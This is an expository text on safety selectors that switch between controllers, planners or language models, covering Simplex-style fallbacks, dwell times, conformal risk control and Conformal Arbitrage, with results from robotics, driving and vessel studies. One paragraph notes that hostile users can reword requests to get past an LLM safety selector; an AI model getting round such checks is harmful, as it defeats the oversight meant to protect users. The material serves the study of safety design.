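A selector that checks every switch against recoverable states is safe however often it switches. One that follows another rule, such as using whichever controller has performed best in similar states, can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. (A stable controller brings the machine back to its target state after a disturbance.)

The standard example comes from Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. Two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how far a machine is from its target, and one of two matrices determines how they change, with $\dot{x} = A_1 x$ or $\dot{x} = A_2 x$. In the version taught at TU Delft, the matrices are

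$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under either matrix alone, the state spirals in toward the target. If time is in seconds, a full turn takes about 0.2 seconds and reduces the distance to the target by 18%. The spirals are stretched along the $x_2$ axis for $A_1$ and along the $x_1$ axis for $A_2$. If the selector uses $A_1$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs and $A_2$ when they have the same sign, every quarter turn starts on the narrow axis of a spiral and ends on its long axis. The stretching multiplies the distance by 3.16 and the damping reduces it by only 5%, so the distance triples every quarter turn and the machine runs out of control. With the opposite rule, the distance falls to 30% of its previous value every quarter turn, much faster than under either controller alone.

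Testing the controllers separately would not reveal this danger, and testing fixed blends of them would not either, since every weighted average of $A_1$ and $A_2$ is stable too. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) describes such systems as a known phenomenon in two dimensions.

Lin and Antsaklis (2009) explain in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that frequent switching adds energy faster than the controllers can absorb it. The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, which the selector must wait between switches. If every controller is stable and the equations are linear, a long enough dwell time always makes the combination stable. For Branicky's pair, a stay of $t$ seconds with one controller multiplies the distance by at most $\sqrt{10}\,e^{-t}$, which is less than 1 once $t$ exceeds 1.15 seconds. The harmful rule switches every 0.05 seconds.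 Occasional shorter stays don't break stability if the average stay is long enough.

Another remedy uses the system's state, rather than elapsed time, to decide when switching is allowed. *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives each controller its own measure of energy, which falls while that controller is active. The system stays stable if the selector returns to a controller only when that controller's measure is lower than it was when the selector last left it.

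Rapid switching can also cause problems even when the system is stable. When a machine runs close to a safety limit, small fluctuations can trigger an intervention and cancel it many times a second. This chattering wears out motors and brakes. A dwell time prevents it, but can conflict with the Simplex proof. If the selector had to leave the main controller in charge for a full second, the car in the braking example could accelerate throughout that second and would need 28.4 m of clear road instead of 11.62 m. Designers can avoid this conflict by applying the dwell time only to the fallback, because staying longer with the fallback never breaks the induction.

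Selectors in the same machine can also interfere with each other. Phan and colleagues describe a rover that returns to the last power station when its battery runs low. One selector governs the destination and another governs the steering. Turning back is safe only if the return trip stays within a known energy budget, which only the fallback steering controller guarantees. If the rover turned back while its unverified steering controller was still active, it could run out of power on the way. Phan and colleagues therefore make the two selectors switch together.

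### Choosing among several fallbacks

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) gives the selector more than one fallback. The system is a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. The fallbacks are two versions of a path-following controller, and the paper calculates the states from which each provably returns to the path. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The selector allows a command if at least one fallback could recover from the resulting state. During a recovery it may change to a faster fallback but never to a slower one, so it cannot oscillate between them.

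The researchers first simulated the robot with the same equations as in the proof. They ran each setup 1,000 times, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds each time. The selector looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. With both fallbacks available, the selector could let the robot stray up to 0.71 m under the main controller before intervening, compared with 0.60 m and 0.66 m when only one fallback was available.

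A look-ahead of one step failed on the real robot, which ended up as much as 11 m from its path. The equations leave out wheel slip and motor delays. The table combines Jäger and colleagues' results for circular tracks of three curvatures.

| Look-ahead | One fallback: violations / interventions | One fallback: largest deviation | Two fallbacks: violations / interventions | Two fallbacks: largest deviation |
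|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 19 / 36 | 11.44 m | 8 / 12 | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 27 / 42 | 2.31 m | 9 / 16 | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0 / 86 | 0.94 m | 3 / 43 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0 / 46 | 0.68 m | 0 / 24 | 0.58 m |

At 0.5 seconds, the robot was safe with either fallback alone but had three safety violations with both. Jäger and colleagues traced the violations to moments when the selector switched directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Three violations are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the extra switch can be hazardous when the model is inexact.

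A look-ahead of 0.75 seconds prevented every violation, but the researchers found this value by trial, and the proof does not cover it. The evidence of safety for the real robot is therefore statistical, and 70 interventions without a violation are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

### A limit on average harm

A company that switches between language models has no equations of motion, so it must rely on past cases. It can label the harmful ones and set the selector's threshold so that few of them get through. The harm rate on these cases will slightly understate the rate on new cases, because the company chose the threshold to suit the past ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple correction.

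Let $\lambda$ be the selector's level of caution, so that a higher $\lambda$ sends more cases to the fallback. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the harm in case $i$ at that level, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ be the average harm over $n$ past cases. For a target $\alpha$, the method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

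The expected harm in the next case is then at most $\alpha$. Suppose there are 99 past cases, each either harmful or harmless, and the target is 5%. If $k$ of them are harmful, the left side equals $(k+1)/100$, where the added 1 counts the next case as if it were harmful. At most four of the past cases may therefore be harmful.

The proof compares the chosen threshold with the one we would choose if we already knew the outcome of the next case. That threshold is the smallest $\lambda$ that brings the average harm over all $n+1$ cases down to $\alpha$. The next case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected harm at that threshold is at most $\alpha$. The real method assumes the worst outcome for the next case, so its threshold is at least as cautious. If more caution never increases the harm in any case, the expected harm at the real threshold is also at most $\alpha$.

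The phrase "equally likely to be any of the $n+1$" expresses the assumption of exchangeability. The order of the cases must carry no information, so that nobody could pick out the new case from its content. This holds for random draws from one fixed population but fails under distribution shift.

The proof also requires that harm never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. This assumption is reasonable if the fallback refuses to act and refusing is harmless, but false if the fallback has weaknesses of its own. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the expected harm can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. Their repair assigns each threshold the worst harm that the case would suffer at that threshold or any more cautious one. But if the fallback fails in some case, that case then counts as harmful at every threshold.

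In the earlier example of methods A and B, always using the cautious method B gave a harm rate of 3.8%, and a good selector achieved 1.73%. With the repair, no setting can have a corrected harm rate below B's 3.8%, so conformal risk control cannot certify the selector's improvement. In its basic form, it suits a fallback that is safer in every case, but it is a poor fit for portfolios whose members have different weaknesses. Switching can be safer than every member only in those portfolios.

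Researchers are trying to relax this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two parts and finds that it needs falling harm only to establish stability. Stability means roughly that one extra case has little effect on how well the threshold performs. Other stable ways of choosing a threshold can therefore have similar guarantees. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole policy, where more caution does not always reduce expected harm.

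### What an average leaves out

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee holds on average over both the past cases and the new one. A company has only one set of past cases, and the threshold it chooses from them may be worse than average. Suppose each case becomes harmless above some level of caution, and these levels vary continuously from case to case. With 99 past cases and a 5% target, the true harm rate at the chosen threshold then has a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and about a 9% chance of exceeding 8%.

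Angelopoulos and colleagues also found this spread in their experiments. In one, a program marks the pixels of a medical image that may belong to a polyp in the gut, and the harm is the share of polyp pixels it misses. They set a target of 10% and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, each time using 1,000 images to set the threshold. The average harm was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the target.

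The average also covers different kinds of cases. If 95% of requests are ordinary and end in harm 2% of the time, and the other 5% concern medical emergencies and end in harm 60% of the time, the overall rate is 4.9%, so the selector meets its 5% target even though most of the emergency requests end in harm. A company could calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of case, but it would have to know the kinds in advance and collect enough examples of each.

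Guaranteeing that a harm is rare takes a very large sample. The term $1/(n+1)$ alone must not exceed the target rate, so a target of 5% takes at least 19 cases and a target of one in a thousand takes at least 999, all of them harmless. Hobbs and colleagues report that in commercial aviation a failure counts as extremely improbable at about one in a billion flight hours. To certify a similar rate per case with this method, a company would need about a billion harmless test cases.

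### Conformal Arbitrage

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies conformal risk control to a pair of language models. A Primary model, which is cheaper or more helpful, scores each possible answer to a question. The method keeps every answer whose score is within $\lambda$ of the highest. If only one answer remains, the method uses it. Otherwise, a more cautious Guardian model chooses among them. A higher $\lambda$ therefore sends more questions to the Guardian and gives it more answers to choose from.

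Harm here means the gap between the Guardian's score for the best of all the answers and its score for the best remaining answer. This gap can only shrink as $\lambda$ rises, so the method meets the condition on caution by construction. However, the guarantee is relative to the Guardian's own judgment, so errors the Guardian would make anyway do not count as harm.

In one test, the models answered 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The Primary was the small model GPT-4.1 nano, which got 55.9% right, and the Guardian was the full GPT-4.1, which got 83.3% right. Overman and Bayati used 400 questions to set the threshold and the rest to test it, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. When the target was to score at most 10 percentage points below the Guardian, the pair got 76.6% right. The Guardian handled 62% of the questions,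 and the pair cost about two thirds as much as using the Guardian alone.

Choosing between the models at random, at the same cost, did 3.1 points worse. But at the loosest target, 25 points, random choice was slightly better than the calibrated threshold. The Guardian was more accurate than the pair at every target, so switching here lowered the cost in exchange for a controlled loss of accuracy.

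The other test is more relevant to safety. Overman and Bayati took 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of paired replies that people labeled for helpfulness and harm, and kept only prompts for which the more helpful reply was less safe. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness while ignoring safety. The method met all six of its harm targets on average, and it gave more helpful replies than random switching at the same level of harm.

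The Guardian in this test, however, was a fixed rule, not a model, that used the human safety labels to pick the safer reply every time. The experiment therefore tests the threshold with a perfect fallback, but a deployed system has no such labels for a new request. Overman and Bayati also limit their claims to a single choice from a fixed list, whereas an agent writes free text and acts many times in a row.

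### Which conditions a language-model agent can meet

A Simplex guarantee covers every step of every run, while a conformal guarantee limits only the average harm. The Simplex guarantee requires a definition of the states to avoid, a model that predicts the result of each command, and a fallback that can still avoid those states. A language-model agent can meet all three requirements for some of its actions. If an agent buys supplies with money from an account that only it can draw on, arithmetic predicts the balance after each payment, and the fallback is to stop paying. A selector that blocks any payment larger than the balance will always prevent the agent from overdrawing the account. But no formula can determine whether an invoice is fraudulent or an email will mislead its reader.

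In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division for vehicles and robots that use language models or related systems. They would apply proofs only to the parts whose correctness engineers can specify and check independently, and add a Simplex layer with a verified fallback. They also argue that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the whole system will fail safely in unforeseen conditions.

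In such machines the selector often depends on a learned component to recognize objects and estimate distances, and errors there can invalidate the proof. Zheng and colleagues suggest conformal methods to put limits on these errors. The combined guarantee is then no stronger than the statistical part. If each distance estimate is within its limit 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 estimates in a row are within their limits is only 0.6%.

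Usually, only a statistical limit is available for the text that an agent writes. A company can collect past requests and pay people to label the harmful answers. It can also use refusal as the fallback, although refusing to help someone in an emergency may itself do harm. Exchangeability is harder to achieve. The steps of one task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the agent faces next. The company should therefore count a whole task as one case, which leaves it with far fewer cases.

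Hostile users pose a more serious problem. Requests reworded to get past the selector do not come from the population that the company sampled, so the calculated limit on harm does not apply to them, however many past cases the company used. A successful wording can also spread to other users.

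## Simulation experiments with several planning models

A simulation can run every method on the same cases, whereas a working system's records show results only for the method it used. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein used simulations to test their mixture of full and reduced models. Other simulations test different portfolios, such as a robot's motion planners or the candidate routes of a single driving model.

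### A model with varying detail

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein study stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Such a problem has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, costs $C(s,a)$, a start state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $S_G$. Every action has a positive cost until the agent reaches a goal, and at least one policy must be certain to reach a goal from every state.

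Let $\theta(s,a)$ be the set of states to which action $a$ can lead from state $s$. A reduced model has the same states, actions and costs but replaces $\theta(s,a)$ with a subset $\theta'(s,a)$ and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if the sidewalk robot stays on the path with probability 0.9 at high speed, a reduced model that omits the slide raises this probability to 1.

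An outcome selection principle is a rule for deciding which outcomes to keep, such as "only the most likely one" or "all of them". Most reduced models apply one principle to every action in every state. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein start from a portfolio of principles and add a selector $\Phi$, which assigns one of them to each pair of a state and an action. The mixed model then has the transition probabilities

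$$T'(s,a,s') = T_{\Phi(s,a)}(s,a,s')$$

The mixed model is still a stochastic shortest path problem, so any ordinary planner for such problems can solve it. The selector sets the level of detail for each part of the model before the agent starts moving, and the agent doesn't change programs along the way.

In this notation, a state $s'$ is a negative side effect of the reduced model if

$$T(s,a,s') > 0, \qquad D(s') = \text{true}, \qquad s' \notin \theta'(s,a)$$

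where $D(s')$ is true if people have marked $s'$ as an unsafe place to stop and plan.

The last condition shows why the selector has to use the full model before the agent reaches the risky state. If the selector uses the full model only for actions in the road, no action in the mixed model leads into the road, so the planner still doesn't prepare for a slide. If it uses the full model for actions on the sidewalk, the planner prepares an action for the road and takes the danger into account when it chooses a speed.

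### How the selector decides

The experiments use the simplest portfolio, which has two principles: keep the most likely outcome, or keep all of them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call the result a 0/1 reduced model. Even here, finding the best assignment can take longer than solving the reduced problem. If any single outcome is allowed, there are up to $|S|+1$ options for each state and action, and the selector may have to evaluate them all. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about ten million evaluations. The selector therefore relies on an approximation:

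1. People supply features that identify risky states, such as whether the next position is a wall.
2. The program takes random walks of limited length through the problem and makes a small practice problem out of each.
3. It solves the practice problems with LAO*, a search algorithm that finds optimal policies.
4. From the solutions, it estimates how likely the agent is to reach a risky state, given the features of its current state.
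5. In the real problem, it uses the full model wherever this probability is at least 0.25, and the most likely outcome everywhere else.
6. The planner solves the mixed model. If the agent still reaches a state for which it has no action, it plans again from there.

The researchers used thirty samples. They note that the estimates approach the true values as the number of samples and the length of the walks increase. However, thirty is a small number for detecting rare hazards. A kind of hazard that appears in 5% of random walks will be missing from all thirty about 21% of the time.

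A threshold of 0.25 is also high for some hazards, including the one the sidewalk robot faces. At high speed, the robot has a 0.1 probability of sliding on each stretch. With two stretches to go, its chance of sliding at least once is 19%, so the selector would keep using the reduced model. With three to go, the chance is 27%, and the selector would switch to the full model.

### Results in three domains

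The first domain is the charging of parked electric cars, which can also sell power back to the grid. The planner decides every half hour whether to charge, discharge or wait, without knowing exactly when the owner will leave. A state is risky if too little time remains for the car to reach the charge its owner wants. The researchers took 25 representative charging records from four months of data at an American university campus, extended the parking time to up to eight hours, and tested four versions of the rewards.

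The second domain, racetrack, is a standard test problem in which a car has to reach a finish line. The car's acceleration fails with probability 0.1 and changes at random by one unit with probability 0.2. Features such as walls and potholes mark risky states. In the third domain, a boat crosses a grid while the wind changes direction at random. States are risky when the boat's course conflicts with the wind or leads away from the goal.

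Saisubramanian and Zilberstein compared the switching planner with two fixed reduced models. One keeps the most likely outcome of every action, and the other greedily selects two outcomes per action. The table shows results for eight of the sixteen test problems, averaged over 100 simulated trials. "Events" are arrivals in a risky state with no planned action. Extra cost is relative to the optimal policy, and time saved is relative to planning with the full model.

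| Problem | Events: one outcome | Events: two outcomes | Events: switching | Extra cost: one outcome / switching | Time saved: one outcome / switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, rewards 2 | 11.88 | 6.60 | 0 | 35% / 5% | 36% / 22% |
| Car charging, rewards 4 | 19.90 | 12.09 | 0 | 32% / 11% | 56% / 46% |
| Racetrack-Square-3 | 20.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 25% / 0.3% | 99.7% / 99.6% |
| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 26.20 | 11.58 | 17.00 | 58% / 17% | 99.6% / 94.4% |
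| Racetrack-Ring-6 | 28.00 | 3.33 | 3.28 | 31% / 8% | 99.3% / 92.1% |
| Sailing-40, goal in corner | 13.51 | 15.98 | 9.88 | 63% / 3% | 76% / 72% |
| Sailing-40, goal in middle | 9.59 | 33.15 | 1.11 | 66% / 3% | 95% / 85% |
| Sailing-80, goal in middle | 52.90 | 11.61 | 0 | 88% / 5% | 93% / 97% |

In all four versions of car charging, switching produced no events, while the model that considered only the most likely outcome produced between 11.88 and 19.90. The paper aggregates these figures over the 25 records, which presumably explains why some exceed the 16 half-hour steps in a parking session. Switching had fewer events than either fixed model in thirteen of the sixteen problems and tied with the two-outcome model in one. The two-outcome model had fewer events than switching in the other two, Racetrack-Square-3 (0 against 0.20) and Racetrack-Ring-5 (11.58 against 17.00).

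Saisubramanian and Zilberstein observe that harm falls as the model becomes more detailed. Two of the sailing problems are exceptions. With the goal in the middle of the 40-grid, keeping two outcomes instead of one more than tripled the number of events, from 9.59 to 33.15. Where the detail is added apparently matters more than how much is added, because a second outcome that doesn't include the danger can lead the planner onto a different route without preparing it for what happens there.

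Switching also produced better plans, which cost 0.3% to 17% more than the optimal policy, compared with 9% to 88% more for plans based on the most likely outcome. Its planning times are less favorable than the percentage savings suggest. On Racetrack-Ring-6, savings of 99.3% and 92.1% mean that planning takes 0.7% and 7.9% of the full model's time, a more than tenfold difference. On two problems, however, switching was faster than the model needing the least computation, because the agent replanned less often and the published times include replanning.

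### What the harm count leaves out

The full model prepares an action for every possible state, so by definition it would have zero events on every problem. As with the sidewalk robot, the experiments can therefore show only that switching keeps most of this protection with a fraction of the planning time.

The simulations also count only replanning in a bad place. A sidewalk robot that slides into the road scores zero if it has an action ready. Every event counts the same, whether the agent faces a pothole or a car owner has to wait another hour for the battery. Replanning in the road may well be more dangerous than following a prepared plan, but the simulations don't test this because they don't measure accidents.

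The simulated world also follows the full model exactly, so the experiments do not test what happens when that model is wrong. People still have to mark the risky states in advance, and Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave identifying risks automatically to future work. They say a different threshold would change both the sensitivity to side effects and the computing time, but they report results only for 0.25, so it is unclear how much the zeros for car charging depend on that choice.

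### Pricing in the ignored outcomes

A planner can also allow for a hazard without including it as an outcome. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018), in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, which introduced the portfolio, also proposed adjusting the cost of each action to account for the outcomes that the reduced model drops. The adjusted cost is

$$C'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \sum_{s' \in \theta'(s,a)} T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

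Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total cost, in the full model, of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterward. The sum is the part of that cost the reduced model already includes. The difference is the cost the planner should assign to the action itself.

For the sidewalk robot, the adjusted costs are those of the full model, 4 minutes at high speed and 2.6 at low speed, so a planner whose model omits the slide will now go slowly. Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that exact cost adjustment always leads to the optimal action if the goal remains reachable in the reduced model.

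Computing $Q^*$ and $V^*$ requires solving the full problem, which the reduced model was meant to avoid. The researchers therefore solved small sample problems exactly and learned to predict the adjusted cost from features of the state. In most of their sailing problems, combining these approximate costs with the 0/1 model gave almost optimal plans while keeping the savings in time. The researchers measured cost and time but not harm.

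Cost adjustment makes the robot slide a fifth as often, but the robot still has no plan for being in the road when it does slide. The 0/1 model can provide that plan, so the two techniques complement each other.

### Keeping a different outcome

Much of the harm from a reduced model may come from a poor choice of which outcome to keep. Pineda and Zilberstein (2014) tested this in *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* with a simulated car that travels between places on a triangular map. Each move may cause a flat tire, only some places have a spare, and a car with a flat and no spare is stuck. A planner that keeps a single outcome can assume either that the tire never goes flat or that it always does.

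The planner that assumed a flat tire after every move reached the goal in all 100 trials on each of ten versions of the problem. The planner that assumed no flats reached it in 60 trials on the first version, 15 on the second, 4 on the third, 2 on the fourth and none on the rest. The two models are equally simple, but the pessimistic one works because its plans rely on places with spare tires.

Pineda and Zilberstein also compared the best single-outcome model of a racetrack with the best two-outcome model. In three cases, the single-outcome model raised the expected cost by 14%, 29% and 20% over the optimum, and the two-outcome model raised it by 0.8%, 6.8% and 3.8%. To find the best models, they had to calculate the exact performance of each candidate, whereas Saisubramanian and Zilberstein chose the outcomes in their two-outcome model greedily. The 2019 experiments did not compare the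 switching planner with a carefully chosen fixed model, which would have been a stronger baseline, or with a pessimistic one, which might have been stronger still.

### Checking a simple plan with a detailed model

The selectors described so far decide from features before any plan exists. In *Plan-Time Multi-Model Switching for Motion Planning*, Styler and Simmons (2017) let a robot plan first. Their framework finds a route with the simplest model and then simulates it in the most detailed one, which takes far less time than planning with that model. If the simulation predicts a collision, the framework tests the failing stretch in successively more detailed models. It replans that stretch with the first model in which the route fails, assuming that this model contains the information the simpler ones lacked.

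Simulations of the framework used a robot that pulls a trailer through hospital corridors partly blocked by gurneys. The seven planning models differed in whether they included the robot's heading, trailer, speed and acceleration. Over ten corridors with 100 trials each, the robot succeeded in 62% of trials using only the simplest model and 97% using only the most detailed. It succeeded in 94% when switching among all seven models and 93% when switching between the simplest and the most detailed, neither of which differs significantly from 97%.

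Whether switching saved time depended on which models were available. Adjusted for the number of planning attempts, the average time was 1.45 seconds with the most detailed model, 0.94 when switching between two models, and 4.12 when switching among all seven. Two crowded corridors caused most of the delay. In one, the selector first tried an intermediate model that took much longer to plan with than the most detailed one. Without those two corridors, switching among all seven was fastest, at 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.48 for two models and 0.92 for the most detailed model.

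In one corridor, adding the robot's heading to the simplest model also lowered the success rate, from 48% to 18%. The robot could now plan routes closer to the corners of the gurneys, but neither model included the trailer, which hit them.

The check also failed to predict some collisions, in up to 3% of trials depending on the model that produced the route. Even the most detailed model left out the trailer's mass, so it could not predict exactly how the trailer would swing.

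A selector can also learn from experience which planner suits a situation. In *Learning Metareasoning Policies for Motion Planning*, Gopal trained a neural network to choose among eight combinations of planners for a simulated ground robot. Switching improved the robot's success rate in eight test scenarios. Gopal also compared the network with a selector that follows fixed rules, in two scenarios unlike any the robot had experienced.

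### Switching to a recovery method

Other designs pair a planner or policy that pursues the task with one that avoids harm. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2021) trains both by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. The harm-avoiding policy serves as a fallback, like the backup controller in the Simplex architecture, but it is unverified.

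The selector depends on a learned estimate of future danger. It starts from a set of recorded examples that include safety violations, and training continues while the robot practices. For each state and proposed action, the estimate $Q_{\text{risk}}$ should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + (1 - c(s))\,\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if the state violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

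The discount $\gamma$ determines how early the switch happens. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.8, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a collision is certain unless the recovery policy intervenes. Eight steps before the collision, the estimate is $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so the selector does not switch. At seven steps it is 0.21, and the recovery policy takes over. If a heavy robot needs ten steps to stop, the switch comes too late even though the estimate is exactly right.

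Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the design on six simulated tasks and on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. They compared it with five earlier methods that train a single policy to balance the task against safety. In every simulated task, Recovery RL achieved at least twice as many successes per violation as the best of the five. The comparison supports separating the two goals, but it doesn't show that the system is safer than its own recovery policy, which isn't trained to finish the task and could stay where it is safe.

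Svegliato, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, use metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, to handle several dangers at once. One process carries out the task while separate safety processes each watch for one danger and recommend changes to the system's behavior. When the recommendations conflict, another component chooses among them based on the severity of the dangers and the interference with the task. The researchers found this design effective on a simulated planetary rover. An earlier design for autonomous driving, in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, is closer to ordinary switching. It alternates between a main decision process and a set of handlers for situations that the main process cannot resolve.

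Like the 0/1 model, these designs depend on people to list the dangers or exceptions, but each safety process can stay small because it has to model only the danger it guards against. The component that resolves conflicts must then handle any danger that arises from two processes together, such as a rover avoiding a crevice by driving into a dust storm.

Most research on metareasoning has other aims. *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) is about choosing which states a planner should treat as identical, which trades policy quality against computing time. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes write in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* that most existing methods control only how long an agent thinks before it acts.

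The SOFAI ("slow and fast AI") project bases its selector on psychology. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano et al., 2021) introduced the idea. A fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience. A separate component then assesses how reliable that answer is and whether there is time for a slow solver, which reasons through the problem. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation in Constrained Environments* (Ganapini, Campbell et al., 2022) tested the design with an agent that crosses a grid and is penalized for breaking constraints. The agent relied on the slow solver at first and increasingly on the fast one as it gained experience, which improved its decisions and its use of resources.

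This selector grows less cautious as its record improves. That is reasonable while the cases stay the same, but a good record on familiar parts of the grid is weak evidence about a new hazard. The penalties are part of the agent's score, so the average score could also improve despite a few serious violations.

### Choosing among the outputs of one model

Recent driving models can propose several routes for the same scene, which allows a different kind of selection. *AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) presents a selector for Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters. The model proposes eight routes, and by default the car follows the first one. The selector has only 1.7 million parameters and runs in less than a millisecond. It reads a small part of the model's internal representation of the scene, scores each route and estimates its risk of collision and of leaving the road.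 It discards any route for which another is lower on one risk and no higher on the other, then chooses the highest-scoring route that remains.

The researchers used 525 simulated scenes with three decisions in each. They ran all eight routes for every decision, 12,600 runs in total, so they knew the outcome of each possible choice. The default chose a route that led to an at-fault collision or left the road in 6.41% of decisions, compared with 6.10% for a random choice and 4.93% for the selector, which is almost a quarter lower than the default's rate.

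The selector still fell well short of the best route in each case. On the simulator's overall score, which combines safety with progress, the default averaged 0.0611 below the best of the eight routes and the selector averaged 0.0512 below it, closing about 16% of the gap. A version given the routes but not the scene had a failure rate of about 5.65%, so roughly half of the improvement over the default came from recognizing routes that tend to be bad in any scene.

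Wang and colleagues call these results exploratory because they chose the selection rule after analyzing outcomes in the same scenes. They also tested each decision separately, whereas a real car would choose a new route many times per trip. Because all eight routes come from one model, they may contain the same mistakes. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the selector may have no safe route to choose.

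*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback for an autonomous vessel between an alert and the moment a remote operator takes over. The alert switches the vessel from its usual navigation method to the fallback. A conventional program then draws up to fifteen short, straight paths and checks that each stays on open water. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, receives the camera picture with the numbered paths and picks one, or tells the vessel to hold its position. The model therefore chooses among actions rather than reasoning methods, and only from the options the program allows.

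The main tests concern this last choice. Christensen and colleagues prepared ten harbor scenes for each of four hazards: a flag that warns of divers, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and warning signs with an AI image editor. At least eleven people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best system, which took a majority vote over three answers from GPT-5, chose an acceptable action in 68% of scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path farthest to starboard in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the best system's 95% interval runs from 52% to 80% and overlaps the intervals for both simple rules.

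In the ten fire scenes, the researchers also simulated the boat's movement at one knot. After a minute, the language model's choices had taken it 3.5 meters farther from the fire on average, while staying on course had brought it 4.3 meters closer. The language model's results ranged from 19.5 meters farther away to 0.9 meters closer. Holding position had a better worst case because it never brought the boat closer.

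The models were better at describing scenes than at turning a sensible description into a specific path. GPT-5 at its highest settings scored 0.87 out of 1 for recognizing the hazard, its implications and a suitable response. Most failures to recognize the hazard happened because it was hard to see. The worst-scoring quarter of answers from all models included 64% of the answers about diver flags, which are small and easy to mistake for a buoy, but only 1% of those about fires.

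Speed was another problem. In five runs on the water, the researchers triggered the alert by hand, and their model took about 30 seconds to choose a path. Christensen and colleagues cite a study of automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take control. A fallback this slow might therefore choose its path only after a person has taken over. A faster setting of GPT-5 answered in about 7 seconds and chose an acceptable action in 60% of the test scenes.

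## Do different systems fail on the same cases?

A selector cannot pick a safe answer if every member of its portfolio gives a dangerous one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that if all the language models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of requests, no router choosing among them can be right on a share greater than $1-\beta$.

Suppose a portfolio has two members that each fail in 5% of cases. A perfect selector fails only when both members fail, so its failure rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5%, depending on how often their failures coincide. Engineers once assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that both would fail in only 0.25% of cases.

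### Why separately built programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this assumption is usually wrong. Imagine everyone who might write a program to a given specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose programs would fail on input $x$. If we pick two of these programs at random, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability of a joint failure is

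$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate of joint failure we would expect if failures were independent. The variance cannot be negative, so the actual rate is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Joint failures can exceed the expected rate even if the programmers don't copy each other, because they will tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

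Suppose $\theta$ is 0.5 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail together 0.25% of the time, but the variance of $\theta$ adds 2.25 percentage points, making the actual rate 2.5%. When one program fails, the input must be among the difficult 10%, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

A majority vote among three such programs fails on half of the difficult inputs, no better than using one program. A perfect selector would fail only when all three do, or 1.25% of the time, but it would need some way to tell which program was right.

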